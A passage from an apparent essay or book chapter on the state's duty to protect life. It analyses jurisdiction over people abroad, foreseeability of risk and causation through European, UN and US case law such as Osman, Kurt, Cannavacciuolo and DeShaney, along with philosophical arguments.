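Six young people from Portugal asked the European Court to take a similar step. In Duarte Agostinho, they complained that emissions from Portugal and 32 other states exposed them to heatwaves and wildfires. The Court ruled in April 2024, on the same day it found against Switzerland in KlimaSeniorinnen, a climate case brought by Swiss residents. It held that the applicants were within Portugal's jurisdiction but not that of any of the other states. Their complaint against Portugal failed because they had not used the Portuguese courts.

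The Court accepted that states control the emissions from their territory and that these emissions harm people elsewhere, but it did not think this was enough to establish jurisdiction over those people. The applicants had argued that a state has jurisdiction over people if it controls their interests, such as their interest in staying alive. The Court replied that jurisdiction abroad generally requires control over the person. Otherwise, it said, states could owe duties to people almost anywhere in the world, with no clear limit and no way to predict to whom, and the Convention would become a global climate treaty.

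This is close to the objection on the forum. It is a reasonable worry about greenhouse gases, because every tonne emitted in Norway affects people in every country. But it is a much weaker reason to exclude the smelter's victims, because the wind and the height of the chimney determine who they are, and A's ministry could map the affected area.

The Court also seems to assume that a duty to more people must be a heavier duty. That is true of the famine, since every extra person needs an extra ration. But the smelter needs only one filter, which costs the same whether ten people live downwind or ten thousand. More people downwind would make it reasonable to demand a more expensive filter, but A would not have to fit one for each of them. If a state need only control dangerous activities at home, it can owe this duty to a very large number of foreigners without having to do correspondingly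 more. Cutting a whole country's emissions is much more expensive than fitting a filter, but a court could consider the size of that burden after accepting jurisdiction.

### What the United States rejects

Abungu argues that the United States may be violating the right to life. This argument assumes that a state must protect people from private companies and, for deaths in other countries, that the Covenant applies to people abroad. The US government has rejected both premises, in its observations of 6 October 2017 on the draft general comment and again in the U.S. State Department's *Fifth periodic report submitted by the United States of America* (2021).

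The State Department argues that the Covenant covers only people who are both within a state's territory and subject to its jurisdiction, because article 2(1) joins the two conditions with "and". It says the Covenant therefore does not cover a sailor on an American ship on the high seas, who is under American jurisdiction but outside American territory. History gives this argument some support. Eleanor Roosevelt, who represented the United States in the negotiations, said in 1950 that her government wanted the reference to territory so that it would not have to legislate for people in occupied Germany, Austria and Japan.

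The Committee has long read the two conditions as alternatives. In the 1981 case of Sergio López Burgos, whom Uruguayan agents had kidnapped in Buenos Aires, it said it would be unconscionable to let a state do to people abroad what it could not do to them at home. In 2004 the International Court of Justice also concluded that the Covenant applies when a state exercises jurisdiction outside its territory. A U.S. State Department legal memo (2014), written in 2010 by Harold Koh, then the department's legal adviser, acknowledged that the Court, the Committee and several close allies had all questioned the American reading. Koh argued that the United States must respect Covenant rights wherever it has effective control over a person or situation, but must ensure them against violation by others only at home. A state would then have a duty not to kill people abroad but no duty to protect their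 lives.

Koh's reason was that a government cannot protect people in another country without exercising authority there, which would conflict with the authority of their own government. This is a good reason not to send A's police into B, but it does not apply to the smelter, because A can protect the people downwind by acting within its own territory.

The State Department's position on private actors is more radical, since it also affects Americans. It says that nothing in article 2 extends a state's obligations to private acts, and that neither the text nor the negotiating history supports a duty to take "reasonable positive measures" or exercise "due diligence" against foreseeable private threats. It also denies that the right to life covers general conditions such as homelessness, dirty water or climate change. It points out that states negotiated a separate covenant on economic and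 social rights for such matters, and that the United States has not joined it.

The argument from the separate covenant has some force against the longest items on the Committee's list. The argument about private acts is harder to accept. Article 2 requires states "to respect and to ensure" rights, and "ensure" seems to add nothing if it only covers the conduct of officials. Article 6 requires the law to protect life, and a law against murder is mainly a law about private people. The United States could answer that it has such laws and that the Covenant requires nothing more. On that reading, a state whose police ignored every report of domestic violence would comply with article 6 as long as murder remained a crime.

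The UN Human Rights Committee kept its wording on both points. It derives the duty concerning private actors from the word "ensure" and the phrase "protected by law". In its *Concluding observations on the fifth periodic report of the United States* (2023), it continued to recommend action on domestic violence and hate crimes. It also regretted that the United States still denied that the Covenant applies abroad, and asked it to review that position in light of the Committee's own decisions, those of the International Court of Justice and the practice of states. On this point, however, it stressed the conduct of a state's "authorities or agents". That phrase describes soldiers and interrogators better than smelter operators, so the Committee's request to the United States was narrower than paragraph 22.

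Just Security, a website on national security law, points out that the American position concerns the jurisdiction clauses of certain treaties, and that it is a mistake to assume it extends to customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. So none of this shows that the United States considers itself free to kill foreigners. It is much less clear that customary law requires a state to protect people abroad from private companies.

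### Is a border a good reason?

Some philosophers think a state's authority over people explains why it owes them more than it owes others. In *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005), Thomas Nagel argues that a state forces its members to obey rules it makes in their name, and so owes them a justification, and a degree of equality, that it does not owe to outsiders. This is a reason to favour residents over foreigners in providing schools or pensions. It is a poor reason to let foreigners die, and Nagel does not use it that way, since he thinks basic humanitarian duties apply to everyone.

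A related argument is based on democracy. A's taxpayers can vote out a government that spends their money badly, and they share in the protection that money buys. In a 2012 article on the reach of the European Convention, Samantha Besson connects human rights with this kind of political relationship between a state and the people subject to it. If A took charge of health care in B, B's people would be subject to a powerful institution they could not vote out. But the argument supports the opposite conclusion about the smelter, because A's voters get the copper, the wages and the tax revenue, while the people breathing the fumes have no vote on its licence.

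The strongest defence of borders treats them as a division of labour. In *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* (1988), Goodin argues that everyone has duties to everyone else, and that states exist partly to assign this work. A hospital assigns each patient to a doctor because patients do better that way, not because a doctor's own patients matter more than others. Likewise, B's government should normally protect B's people, since it knows the country and can pass laws there. But B's government cannot inspect a smelter in A. If the purpose is to give each job to whoever can do it, A should inspect the smelter, but the territorial test assigns that job to nobody.

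Cosmopolitans, who hold that people have equal moral standing whatever their nationality, object to all these defences. Simon Caney argues in *Justice Beyond Borders* (2005) that the usual justifications for human rights appeal to what all people share, such as the capacity to suffer or to make plans, so it would be arbitrary for the rights to stop at a border. Singer had also made no exception for distance. A death in B matters as much as one in A, as Goodin would agree, but this does not tell us which government should send the grain. Every country with a surplus could relieve the famine, and, as O'Neill would point out, nobody has assigned the task to A.

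So there is a principled reason to treat the famine differently from the smelter, but it does not excuse A from helping. In Goodin's hospital, if a doctor falls ill, the others have to look after that doctor's patients. Similarly, if B's government cannot or will not feed its people, the duty returns to everyone who can help. The covenant on economic and social rights partly recognises this duty by requiring states to act through "international assistance and co-operation", although it does not specify how much each must give.

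Dividing the work of protecting life by country has also left the richest governments responsible for people who are already fairly safe, and some of the poorest responsible for people in great danger. Norway could buy a great many bed nets for Malawi for the price of a rescue helicopter. But under every test of jurisdiction described here, a Malawian child who dies of malaria has no claim on Norway under the right to life. A cosmopolitan can accept that this is the law and still think Norway has failed the child.

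## Foreseeability: what the state knew or should have known

A Malawian child with malaria may have no claim on Norway, but Malawi has a duty to protect that child's life. Its government knows that malaria will kill children this year, though it doesn't know which ones. Whether this knowledge obliges a state to act is a question of foreseeability, the second of the five conditions. European judges first developed this condition in a case about one dangerous man, and have since adapted it to cases about violent marriages, a rubbish tip, asbestos and buried waste.

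### The killing of Ali Osman

In 1986 the headmaster of a London school noticed that a teacher, Paul Paget-Lewis, had become attached to a pupil, Ahmet Osman. Paget-Lewis gave the boy money, took photographs of him and once followed him home by car. He also harassed Ahmet's friend Leslie Green, whom he accused of coming between him and Ahmet. In March 1987 sexual graffiti about the two boys appeared around the school, and somebody stole their files from the office. In April Paget-Lewis, who had taken that surname from a pupil at an earlier school, changed it to Osman.

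The headmaster spoke to the police five times that spring. A psychiatrist working for the education authority interviewed Paget-Lewis three times and concluded that he had personality problems but was not mentally ill. In August the authority reprimanded him and let him teach at other schools. Between May and November someone put a brick through the Osmans' window, burst tyres on their car and glued the lock of their front door.

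In December Paget-Lewis drove into a van in which Leslie was a passenger. According to the van's driver, Paget-Lewis said that in a few months he would be "doing life". The following week he told education officials that he would not do a "Hungerford" in a school but would see the deputy head, Mr Perkins, at home. He was referring to the massacre in Hungerford earlier that year. The police asked the station near Perkins's house to keep a casual eye on the house. On 17 December they went to arrest Paget-Lewis for criminal damage, but he was out teaching at another school. They put his name on the national police computer and did little else to find him.

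In January he stole a shotgun. On 7 March 1988 he shot dead Ahmet's father, Ali Osman, and seriously wounded Ahmet. He then drove to Perkins's house, where he wounded Perkins and killed his son. When the police arrested him the next morning, he asked, "why didn't you stop me before I did it".

In *Case of Osman v. the United Kingdom* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights set out the test it still uses when one person threatens another. A state breaches its duty if its authorities knew, or ought to have known at the time, of "a real and immediate risk to the life of an identified individual" and failed to take measures within their powers that might reasonably have been expected to avoid it. The Court added that the duty must not place an impossible or disproportionate burden on the authorities.

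The judges voted seventeen to three that there was no breach of the right to life. The majority could not identify a point when the police should have realised that Paget-Lewis might kill the Osmans. When the headmaster first called the police, nobody had suggested that Ahmet's life was in danger. The vandalism was not life-threatening, and there was no evidence of who did it. Paget-Lewis's most alarming remarks seemed to concern Perkins or Leslie. On the separate question of causation, the majority doubted that searching his home or trying to detain him in a psychiatric hospital would have achieved anything.

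Judge De Meyer, joined by two colleagues, thought the police could hardly have doubted by December that worse was coming. His argument is good because the majority largely considered the warnings one at a time. No single warning proved that Paget-Lewis meant to kill anyone, but together they showed a man who had taken a boy's surname, had probably harassed the boy's family for months, had talked about a massacre and had then disappeared. The majority's strongest point was that Perkins seemed to be the person in danger. But Paget-Lewis blamed several people for the same grievance, and it is hard to see why a threat to one of them should have reassured the police about the others.

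### Knowledge, hindsight and proof

The test covers what officials knew and what they would have known if they had done their work with reasonable care. Lawyers call the second kind imputed knowledge. Without it, a police force could avoid its duty by not reading the letters it receives.

Even actual knowledge can be hard to establish. Two detectives did not remember hearing about the graffiti or the stolen files, and no police notes of the meetings survived. The European Court accepted that the headmaster had probably told them. It also said that poor record-keeping had not stopped the police from recognising a threat to life, because the detective who reviewed the case in December knew of all the allegations and still found no evidence against Paget-Lewis.

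The words "at the time" protect officials from being judged with hindsight, which is a well-documented source of error. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of obscure historical events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas, and told some of them how the events had ended. People who were told the ending judged it more likely, given the earlier facts, than people who were not. A judge who reads the Osman file already knows about the shotgun, but the detective was dealing with a jealous teacher and a broken windscreen, and most such cases do not end in murder.

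The British government argued for a much higher threshold, under which the authorities must have taken responsibility for the victim's safety and their failure must amount to gross dereliction or wilful disregard of their duty. The Court rejected the requirement of gross negligence. The family need only show that the authorities did not do everything that could reasonably be expected of them to avoid a risk they knew or should have known about.

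The family must still prove what the police knew and had on file. If an officer never wrote anything down, the carelessness the family is complaining about may also deprive it of the evidence it needs. The European Court has partly corrected this in later cases by holding that the duty to protect life includes finding out how serious a threat is.

### When the danger is at home

The requirement that a risk be immediate works less well for domestic violence than for threats from an armed stranger. According to Strasbourg Observers (2019), a blog about the European Court, Judge Pinto de Albuquerque argued in 2013 that in domestic violence it is often too late to intervene once the risk is immediate, and that a present risk should be enough. Deka Chambers' *Failure to remove claims* (2022) notes that the Court's Grand Chamber, which hears its most important cases, first addressed the problem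 directly in *Case of Kurt v. Austria* (2021).

On 22 May 2012 Senay Kurt told the Austrian police that her husband had choked and raped her three days earlier. She said that since March he had threatened every day to kill her, or to kill their children in front of her. He already had a conviction for attacking her. The police quickly interviewed the whole family, photographed her injuries and checked whether her husband had a registered gun. They then barred him for two weeks from the family home and from her parents' flat. The order did not cover the children's school, and nobody warned the teachers. Three days later he went to the school, asked to speak to his son and fatally shot him in the basement.

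The Grand Chamber held that when someone reports domestic violence, the authorities must themselves assess the risk that it will become lethal. They may not rely on the victim's view alone, because frightened people often play down the danger or withdraw complaints. They must look for information and consider everyone who may be at risk. They must also take account of how such violence tends to escalate when they decide whether a risk is "immediate", so a risk can be immediate even if nobody could say when or where the attack would come.

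This lets general knowledge count in an individual case. Research shows that violence often gets worse when a woman tries to leave an abusive partner. If a woman who is filing for divorce makes a first complaint, a police officer who knows this should be more worried than her reported injuries alone would suggest.

The judges nevertheless found, by ten votes to seven, that Austria had not breached the boy's right to life. The majority thought his mother had been the main target, and saw no sign that his father would get a gun and attack him at school. The dissenters said that the father had explicitly threatened to kill the children, and that a violent man may attack children to punish their mother. They also criticised the police for not looking further into whether the father could get a gun.

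The majority accepted that the police had not explicitly assessed the risk to the children separately, but said that doing so would have changed nothing, given the information then available. This reasoning is the weakest part of the judgment, because the purpose of an assessment is to find information that the police do not yet have. A few questions about the threats against the children might have led to a call to the school, though nobody can know whether that would have saved the boy.

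### Written warnings and published science

In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the authorities had a report warning of the danger. Several districts of Istanbul had used the same rubbish tip since the 1970s, and people had built houses below it without permission. Housing Rights Watch's *Öneryildiz v. Turquie* recounts that an expert report of 7 May 1991 pointed out that nobody had taken measures to prevent an explosion of the methane from the rotting refuse. The mayors concerned took one another to court over the report and were still litigating when the methane exploded on 28 April 1993, burying more than ten houses in waste and killing thirty-nine people.

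The European Court found that Turkey had breached the right to life. The authorities had had almost two years' notice of a specific danger, although no expert could have predicted the day of the explosion. They did not know which residents would die, but they knew that the people at risk lived at the bottom of the tip. In this kind of case, the potential victims need only belong to a group that the authorities can locate. The residents had broken planning rules, but that did not make the danger to them any harder to foresee.

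In Brincat v Malta (2014), the applicants included men who had repaired ships at a state-run dockyard and breathed in asbestos there for decades. One worker had died of mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes. The Court pointed to research published in medical journals from the 1930s onwards and concluded that the government had known of the danger, or should have known, since at least the early 1970s.

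It is fair to say that Malta should have known the published science on asbestos, because it ran the dockyard and the research had been consistent for years. A state cannot read every scientific paper, and many papers turn out to be wrong, so it would be less fair to blame a government for missing one surprising study about a product it had never licensed or used.

### Uncertain science and the precautionary principle

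*Case of Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025) concerned an area between Naples and Caserta known as the Terra dei Fuochi, or Land of Fires. For decades, criminal gangs, businesses and residents had dumped, buried and burned waste there, much of it hazardous. About 2.9 million people live in the ninety municipalities Italy has listed as affected.

A parliamentary commission reported in 1996 that the authorities had known about the illegal dumping since at least 1988. In 1997 an informer from one of the criminal organisations described it to parliament, which kept his evidence secret until 2013. Studies published in 2004 found rising cancer mortality in parts of the area, but did not prove that the waste caused it. In 2011 the US Navy told its personnel in some districts to take precautions. According to the Court, Italy made no systematic effort to identify the polluted areas until 2013.

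Italy argued that nobody had proved the pollution had caused any particular applicant's illness. The European Court replied that the applicants did not need such proof. They had lived for a considerable time in places that Italy itself had listed as affected, which was enough to show a real and imminent risk. The Court had been stricter in Brincat, where it applied the right to life only to the worker who had died and considered the surviving workers' claims under the right to private life.

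The Court relied on what it called a precautionary approach. It reasoned that the duty to protect life included investigating the risk, so Italy could not use its failure to investigate as evidence that it had no such duty. This argument is sound, because if ignorance were a defence, a government that suspected its water was poisonous would be better off not testing it.

Heri (2025), writing on Strasbourg Observers, describes this as a risk-based approach to causality. According to a conference presentation, *The Case of Cannavacciuolo et al. (ECtHR)* (2025), it was the first time the Court had found a real and imminent risk to life in a case of widespread and complex pollution. The Court was by now using "imminent" much more broadly than in ordinary speech, since the people near Naples were in danger every day but the cancers might appear decades later.

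The precautionary principle comes from environmental law. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments facing threats of serious or irreversible damage may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" to justify postponing cost-effective measures. Human rights bodies have adopted the principle gradually. The European Court invoked it in Tătar v Romania (2009), a case about a gold mine that used cyanide, but that judgment concerned private life rather than the right to life. In its 2017 opinion on cross-border harm, the Inter-American Court held that states must apply the principle to protect life and personal integrity where there are plausible signs of serious or irreversible environmental damage. The Human Rights Committee is more guarded. It says in its general comment, in a paragraph about the environment, that states should "pay due regard to the precautionary approach".

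None of these bodies has adopted the strongest version of the principle, which would forbid an activity until someone had proved it safe. Cass Sunstein criticises that version in *Laws of Fear* (2005) because bans also carry risks. Banning a pesticide that might cause cancer may lead to more malaria, so a government that applied the principle consistently could neither allow the pesticide nor ban it. This is a good objection to automatic bans, but a much weaker one to a duty to investigate, because an investigation such as a soil test rarely puts lives at risk.

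The uncertainty in the Italian case was also limited, since it concerned only how far the pollution had spread and whom it had made ill. Italy did not seriously dispute that dioxins and heavy metals are dangerous, and the Court stressed that the authorities had long known of the general risk. It would be a much bigger step to require a state to act on a danger whose existence experts still dispute, such as some of the dangers of AI.

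### The Human Rights Committee's looser wording

The Human Rights Committee asks only whether a threat was reasonably foreseeable. Its general comment does not require the threat to be immediate or the victims to be identifiable. On its face, this test covers far more than the European test for threats from individuals.

The Committee applied its standard in Portillo Cáceres v Paraguay (2019). Rubén Portillo Cáceres, a farmer, lived beside large soybean plantations that growers sprayed with pesticides. In January 2011 he fell ill and died, and others in the community went to hospital with similar symptoms. The Committee found that the spraying was a reasonably foreseeable threat to life because it had contaminated people's drinking water and crops. Paraguay had not enforced its pesticide rules. It also offered no other explanation for the death, which the Committee held against it.

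The spraying was well documented, and the people at risk lived next to the fields. The European Court could probably have reached the same result by following its decision on the rubbish tip. The Committee has also found that some threats are not yet close enough. In 2022 it considered a complaint from Torres Strait Islanders, who said Australia had done too little to protect them from rising seas. It found violations of other rights but not of the right to life, partly because Australia still had ten to fifteen years to protect the islands.

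So the two standards differ less in these decisions than in their wording. The difference is larger for the general conditions that the Committee includes in the duty, such as traffic accidents and malaria. These are foreseeable in the ordinary sense of the word.

### Deaths that a ministry can count in advance

Between 1,700 and 1,800 people died on Great Britain's roads each year from 2012 to 2019. At the start of any of those years, the transport ministry could have forecast the total to within about a hundred. The police looking for Paget-Lewis never had such good reason to expect a death. If a state's duty depended only on how confidently it could predict deaths, its duty to road users would be much stronger than its duty to the Osmans.

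The main weakness of foreseeability as a limit is that it excludes surprises, such as a new virus, but not malaria, house fires or car crashes. It therefore does not refute the objection's claim that nearly all premature deaths are foreseeable, at least as statistics.

Lawyers answer that the state's duty depends on the kind of knowledge it has. If the police know that a particular man is threatening a particular woman, they may have to arrest him or guard her. If a ministry knows only how many people are likely to die, the state must have adequate rules and enforce them. In Cannavacciuolo, the European Court says that states have a "primary duty" to have a legal and administrative framework that deters threats to life. This duty applies even before anyone knows who will be in danger.

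In Mastromatteo v Italy (2002), bank robbers killed a passer-by as they fled. Judges had let some of them out of prison on leave or day release. No official could have known that they would meet this man, so the Court examined whether Italy's system for releasing prisoners protected the public well enough, and found that it did. In Smiljanić v Croatia (2021), a drunk driver with a long record of traffic offences ran a red light and killed someone. Croatia had adequate road laws, but the Court found a breach because the authorities had failed to enforce them effectively against this driver.

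The distinction is reasonable because the police can protect a named person but can't tell from a statistic whom to protect. A ministry can still use statistics to compare roads, speeds and types of vehicle and see where people are dying. It therefore makes sense to require speed limits and brake inspections, but little sense to require personal protection for every road user.

The line between the two kinds of knowledge moves as governments collect better data. Suppose a council finds that three people a year die at one crossroads. It doesn't know who will die next, but it knows almost exactly where to put a traffic light. Its position is then closer to that of the mayors who had people living below their rubbish tip than to that of a ministry with a national total. A government could try to avoid the stricter duty by not examining its figures too closely, but the reasoning in the Italian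 waste case would count against it.

The distinction also does not settle how strict the rules must be. A state can foresee deaths at any speed limit above walking pace, so its duty must be limited by the burden that stricter rules would place on the state and on road users, rather than by foreseeability.

### Are named lives worth more?

A state that spends heavily to rescue a named person, but little to prevent a larger number of anonymous deaths, may be following a common bias. In *The Life You Save May Be Your Own* (1968), the economist Thomas Schelling observed that people will send money for an operation on a six-year-old girl they have read about, yet hardly react to news that underfunded hospitals will cause a few more deaths. The bias can appear even when donors don't know who the person is. Deborah Small and George Loewenstein (2003) asked people to give money to house a poor family.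 People gave more when told that the charity had already chosen the family than when told that it had yet to choose one, although nobody learned which family it was.

Johann Frick defends some priority for identified people in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015). He starts from contractualism, the view that an action is wrong if people could reasonably reject the principles that would permit it. On this view, we compare individuals' complaints and do not add them together. Suppose a mining company can afford either to rescue one trapped miner or to reinforce its tunnels, which would prevent two deaths among its 10,000 workers over the next few years. The trapped miner will certainly die without help. Each of the others faces an extra risk of one in 5,000, so none has a complaint nearly as strong.

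Sophia Reibetanz had objected to this way of counting in *Contractualism and Aggregation* (1998). She argues that if we know a policy will kill somebody, we should count that person's complaint at full strength even though we cannot say who it is. The two miners who later die in the unreinforced tunnels will lose as much as the trapped man would have, and it is not obvious why our ignorance of their names should weaken their claims.

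Frick's view faces a further difficulty when the company has to make the same choice repeatedly. If it always pays for rescues and never for reinforcing the tunnels, each miner is more likely to die than under the opposite policy. Before anyone is trapped, then, every miner has reason to prefer reinforcement. This argument for prevention applies especially strongly to governments, because they usually choose policies for large numbers of people, years in advance.

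Still, rescue deserves some priority for two reasons. It is often more certain to work than prevention, and people may value living in a society that does not leave someone to die when help is within reach. The first reason depends on the chance of success, not on whether we know who is in danger. The second justifies sending a rescue team, but it is a poor reason to let the tunnels collapse.

Sunstein and Vermeule therefore seem right that a government should not ignore deaths just because they are statistical. The law's distinction is easier to defend as a rule about what the state must do than as a judgment about how much each life is worth. The police can reasonably send a car to a woman whose husband is outside with a knife without first comparing her case with a road safety scheme. But when the government sets next year's budget, it should give the people the scheme would save the same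 weight as her.

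## Causation: would the state's action have made a difference?

A government budgeting for a road safety scheme can estimate how many lives the scheme will save. It is much harder to say afterwards whether a particular measure would have saved a particular person. Nobody knows, for example, whether a call to the school would have saved the Kurts' son. The duty to protect life covers only measures with some chance of working, and courts disagree about how large that chance must be.

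### How doing nothing can be a cause

Lawyers usually treat an omission as a cause if the harm would not have happened had the person acted. Suppose a neighbour promises to water a plant while its owner is on holiday, then forgets, and the plant dies. The plant would have lived if the neighbour had watered it, but it would also have lived if the prime minister had, and nobody thinks the prime minister killed it. In *Causation by Omission* (2005), the philosopher Sarah McGrath argues that the difference is normative, because the neighbour was supposed to water the plant and the prime minister was not.

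This fits the legal rule that an omission matters only where there was an obligation to act. But if we must know what a state was obliged to do before we can say that its inaction caused a death, we cannot use causation to work out what it was obliged to do without arguing in a circle. This problem is less serious than it looks, because once somebody names a measure, such as the call to the school, we can ask whether it would have helped before deciding whether the police had to take it.

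### From 40% to 30%

The law of negligence usually asks whether the harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's failure. In 1966 three night watchmen went to a London hospital, vomiting after drinking tea. The doctor on duty did not examine them and told them to see their own doctors. One of them, William Barnett, died of arsenic poisoning. The judge thought the doctor had been negligent, but Barnett's widow lost because her husband would almost certainly have died anyway.

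The claimant has to show a chance of more than 50% that the outcome would have been different if the state had acted. Suppose a woman tells the police that her former husband is threatening to kill her. Women in her position have a 40% risk of being killed within a year, and an alarm and regular police visits would reduce that risk to 30%. The police do nothing and he kills her.

Of a hundred women in her position, forty die without the measure and thirty die with it. If the measure never causes a death, it saves ten of the forty. The chance that it would have saved this woman is therefore ten in forty, or 25%, so her family loses under the but-for test. To win, they would have to identify a measure that would have cut her risk from 40% to below 20%.

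The other thirty-nine families would lose for the same reason. A police force that ignored all hundred women would have let ten of them die needlessly without being legally responsible for any of the deaths. English judges accept this result in medical negligence cases. In Gregg v Scott (2005), a doctor's mistake delayed a man's cancer treatment and reduced his chance of surviving ten years from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords rejected his claim because he would probably not have survived that long even with prompt treatment.

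It may be fair not to make a doctor pay damages for harm that would probably have happened anyway. But the duty to protect life is meant to guide officials before anyone dies. When the police decide whether to install the alarm, they know only that it would reduce the woman's risk by ten percentage points, which is already a good reason to install it.

### A real prospect

The European Court of Human Rights rejected the but-for test in *E. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2002). Three sisters and their brother grew up in Scotland with their mother's partner, W.H. In 1977 one of the girls, aged thirteen, ran away and said that he had tried to rape her. He pleaded guilty to indecent assault and received probation, on the understanding that he would live elsewhere. Social workers suspected that he had moved back in, but did not take the steps that would have let them find out. When the girl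 came before a children's hearing the next year for missing school, the background report did not mention the abuse. In 1988 the sisters told social workers that W.H. had abused them regularly.

The European Court of Human Rights held that the British government could be responsible even if nobody knew whether closer supervision would have stopped him. It was enough that the authorities had failed to take reasonably available measures with "a real prospect of altering the outcome or mitigating the harm". The social workers' failure to investigate and share information had significantly influenced what happened. The case concerned the ban on inhuman treatment, but the Court has since applied the same test to the right to life. It did so, for example, in Opuz v Turkey (2009), where a man shot his mother-in-law dead after years of violence that the family had reported.

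In O'Keeffe v Ireland (2014), the Court applied similar reasoning to a system of rules. Louise O'Keeffe's headmaster sexually abused her in 1973, when she was a pupil at a state-funded primary school under Catholic management. A parent had complained about him two years earlier to the school's manager, a priest, who did not tell the state. The Court asked whether an effective system of protection might have been expected to prevent the abuse or at least reduce the risk. It found, by eleven votes to six, that Ireland had breached its duty by letting the Church run the school without an effective way for the state to receive such complaints. If there had been one, the education department might have heard about the headmaster in time. Nobody could show that the department would have acted, so it mattered that the Court asked only what an effective system might have done.

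English judges describe the European test as the loss of a "substantial chance". Lord Brown used this phrase in Van Colle (2008), a case about a witness whom a defendant had murdered before trial. In other English cases about lost chances, "substantial" usually means only that the chance was not speculative, although it sounds stricter than "real". The European Court has never given a minimum figure, but the woman's 25% chance of being saved would probably be enough there or in an English court. It is much less clear how a court would decide if the measure had reduced her risk only from 40% to 39%, which would have given it a 2.5% chance of saving her.

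The looser test has the opposite fault to the but-for test, since all forty families could now win, although the measure would have saved only ten of the women. One remedy is to find the state responsible in each case but reduce the compensation to reflect the chance lost. The English Court of Appeal separated responsibility from compensation in Sarjantson (2013), after the police had responded slowly to a call about a violent gang. It held that the police could be in breach even if a prompt response would have come too late to help, and that whether it would have helped affected only the damages. Taken literally, that goes further than the real-prospect test, because it doesn't require any prospect that the state's action would have helped.

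Causation can still defeat a claim. L.C.B. v United Kingdom (1998) concerned a woman who developed leukaemia as a child and blamed her father's exposure to radiation during British nuclear tests. She said the authorities should have warned her parents and monitored her health. As Stoyanova recounts, the European Court found it "clearly uncertain" whether monitoring would have led to an earlier diagnosis and made her illness less severe.

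### Control over the danger or the victim

How much a state must do also depends on how much of the situation it controls. In 2002 armed men took hundreds of people hostage in a Moscow theatre. Russian forces pumped in a narcotic gas and stormed the building, and more than a hundred hostages died, most from the gas. In Finogenov v Russia (2011), the European Court accepted the decision to use gas, since the attack had surprised the authorities and they did not control the theatre. It judged the rescue that followed much more strictly and found a breach, because the authorities were in control outside the building and could have planned the evacuation better.

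A state has most control over people it holds. In Daraibou v Croatia (2023), three detained migrants died in a fire at a police station. The Court held the police responsible because they had neither monitored the men properly nor prepared the building for a fire. It did not find that the police should have expected these men to start a fire, but it said that anyone who locks people up must take basic precautions against accidents. The men could not leave, so they depended on the police for safety that free people can partly provide for themselves.

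The same reasoning applies, less strongly, to schools. In Kemaloğlu v Turkey (2012), a small boy froze to death trying to walk home after his school closed early in a snowstorm. The European Court stressed that young children are under the exclusive control of the school authorities. A state also cannot avoid its duty by handing a service to a private body, as Ireland had done.

A state can also have control over the source of the danger. A government that can close a copper smelter is more likely to save lives than one that can only advise people downwind to shut their windows. By licensing the smelter, the government has also allowed someone to expose others to a risk for profit. This makes its failure to protect them closer to a breach of the duty not to kill, which is a reason to hold it to a stronger duty than it would have for a natural danger that was just as easy to reduce.

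A government may not be able to reduce its duties by controlling less, because, as Stoyanova points out, the duties themselves may require more control. The European Court also presumes that a state controls its own territory. A government that has lost control of a region must therefore try to regain it, and a government that never inspected a smelter cannot use its lack of inspectors as a defence.

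### Joshua DeShaney

Under the US Constitution, whether the state has a duty to protect someone depends largely on control. Joshua DeShaney was a boy in Winnebago County, Wisconsin, whose father beat him. The county's social workers received several reports, and one of them visited the home regularly and recorded the injuries she saw. In March 1984, when Joshua was four, his father beat him so badly that he suffered permanent brain damage. The social worker later said she had known she would one day get a call that Joshua was dead.

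The US Supreme Court ruled against Joshua DeShaney by six votes to three in DeShaney v Winnebago County (1989). It held that the constitutional ban on depriving people of life or liberty without due process limits what the state may do to them, but does not require it to protect them from one another. The state would have had a duty to protect Joshua if it had taken him into custody. The majority also remarked that the state had played no part in creating the danger and had not made him more vulnerable to it.

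Lower courts turned this remark into an exception for dangers the state has created. In Kneipp v Tedder (1996), police in Philadelphia stopped a very drunk woman whose husband was helping her home on a cold night. They let him go ahead, then sent her on alone. She was later found unconscious and suffered brain damage. A federal appeals court allowed her claim because the officers had separated her from the person looking after her. Not every federal appeals court accepts the exception.

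The social workers in Wisconsin knew at least as much as those in Scotland, yet the European Court found for the Scottish children. Much of the difference comes from the texts, since the European Convention requires states to "secure" rights and the American clause does not. But the American distinction between creating a danger and failing to prevent one is also less clear than it sounds. Justice Brennan, dissenting, pointed out that Wisconsin directed neighbours, doctors and police officers to report child abuse to the county. Once they had done so, they would naturally think that the matter was in hand. Joshua may have been no worse off than he would have been without social services, but he was worse off than if a neighbour or a doctor had felt obliged to do something. Whether a state has created a danger therefore depends on what we imagine would have happened without its involvement.

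### When there are many causes

Both tests become harder to use when several people or states contribute to the same harm. Suppose a river becomes deadly once it contains 100 units of a poison, and five factories each discharge 30 units into it. If one factory stops, 120 units remain and people still die, so under the but-for test none of the factories caused the deaths.

Some legal theorists use a different test, under which something is a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set. Any four of the factories produce 120 units, which is enough to kill, while any three produce only 90, which is too few. Each factory is therefore a necessary part of a group that could have caused the deaths, so all five count as causes. Stoyanova (2025), in *Causation*, reports that the European Court has never expressly referred to this test. It is unclear how the real-prospect test applies to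 the river, since closing one factory would have saved nobody unless others closed too.

In 2007, the International Court of Justice found that Serbia had failed to try to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica. The court held that a state cannot excuse itself by showing that its own efforts would have failed, because the combined efforts of several states might have succeeded. But it awarded Bosnia no financial compensation, because nobody had shown that the genocide would have been averted if Serbia had done its duty.

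### A drop in the ocean

Climate change has many contributors. In *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v Switzerland* (2024), an association of older Swiss women and four individuals complained that Switzerland was doing too little to protect them from heatwaves. The European Court distinguished four causal links.

1. Greenhouse gas emissions change the climate. This is a question for scientists, and the judges relied on reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body.
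2. Climate change affects the rights people enjoy. This is partly a legal question, because it depends on which harms and risks the rights cover.
3. A state's acts or omissions affect the harm, or the risk of harm, to particular people.
4. One state bears a share of the responsibility for a harm to which many have contributed.

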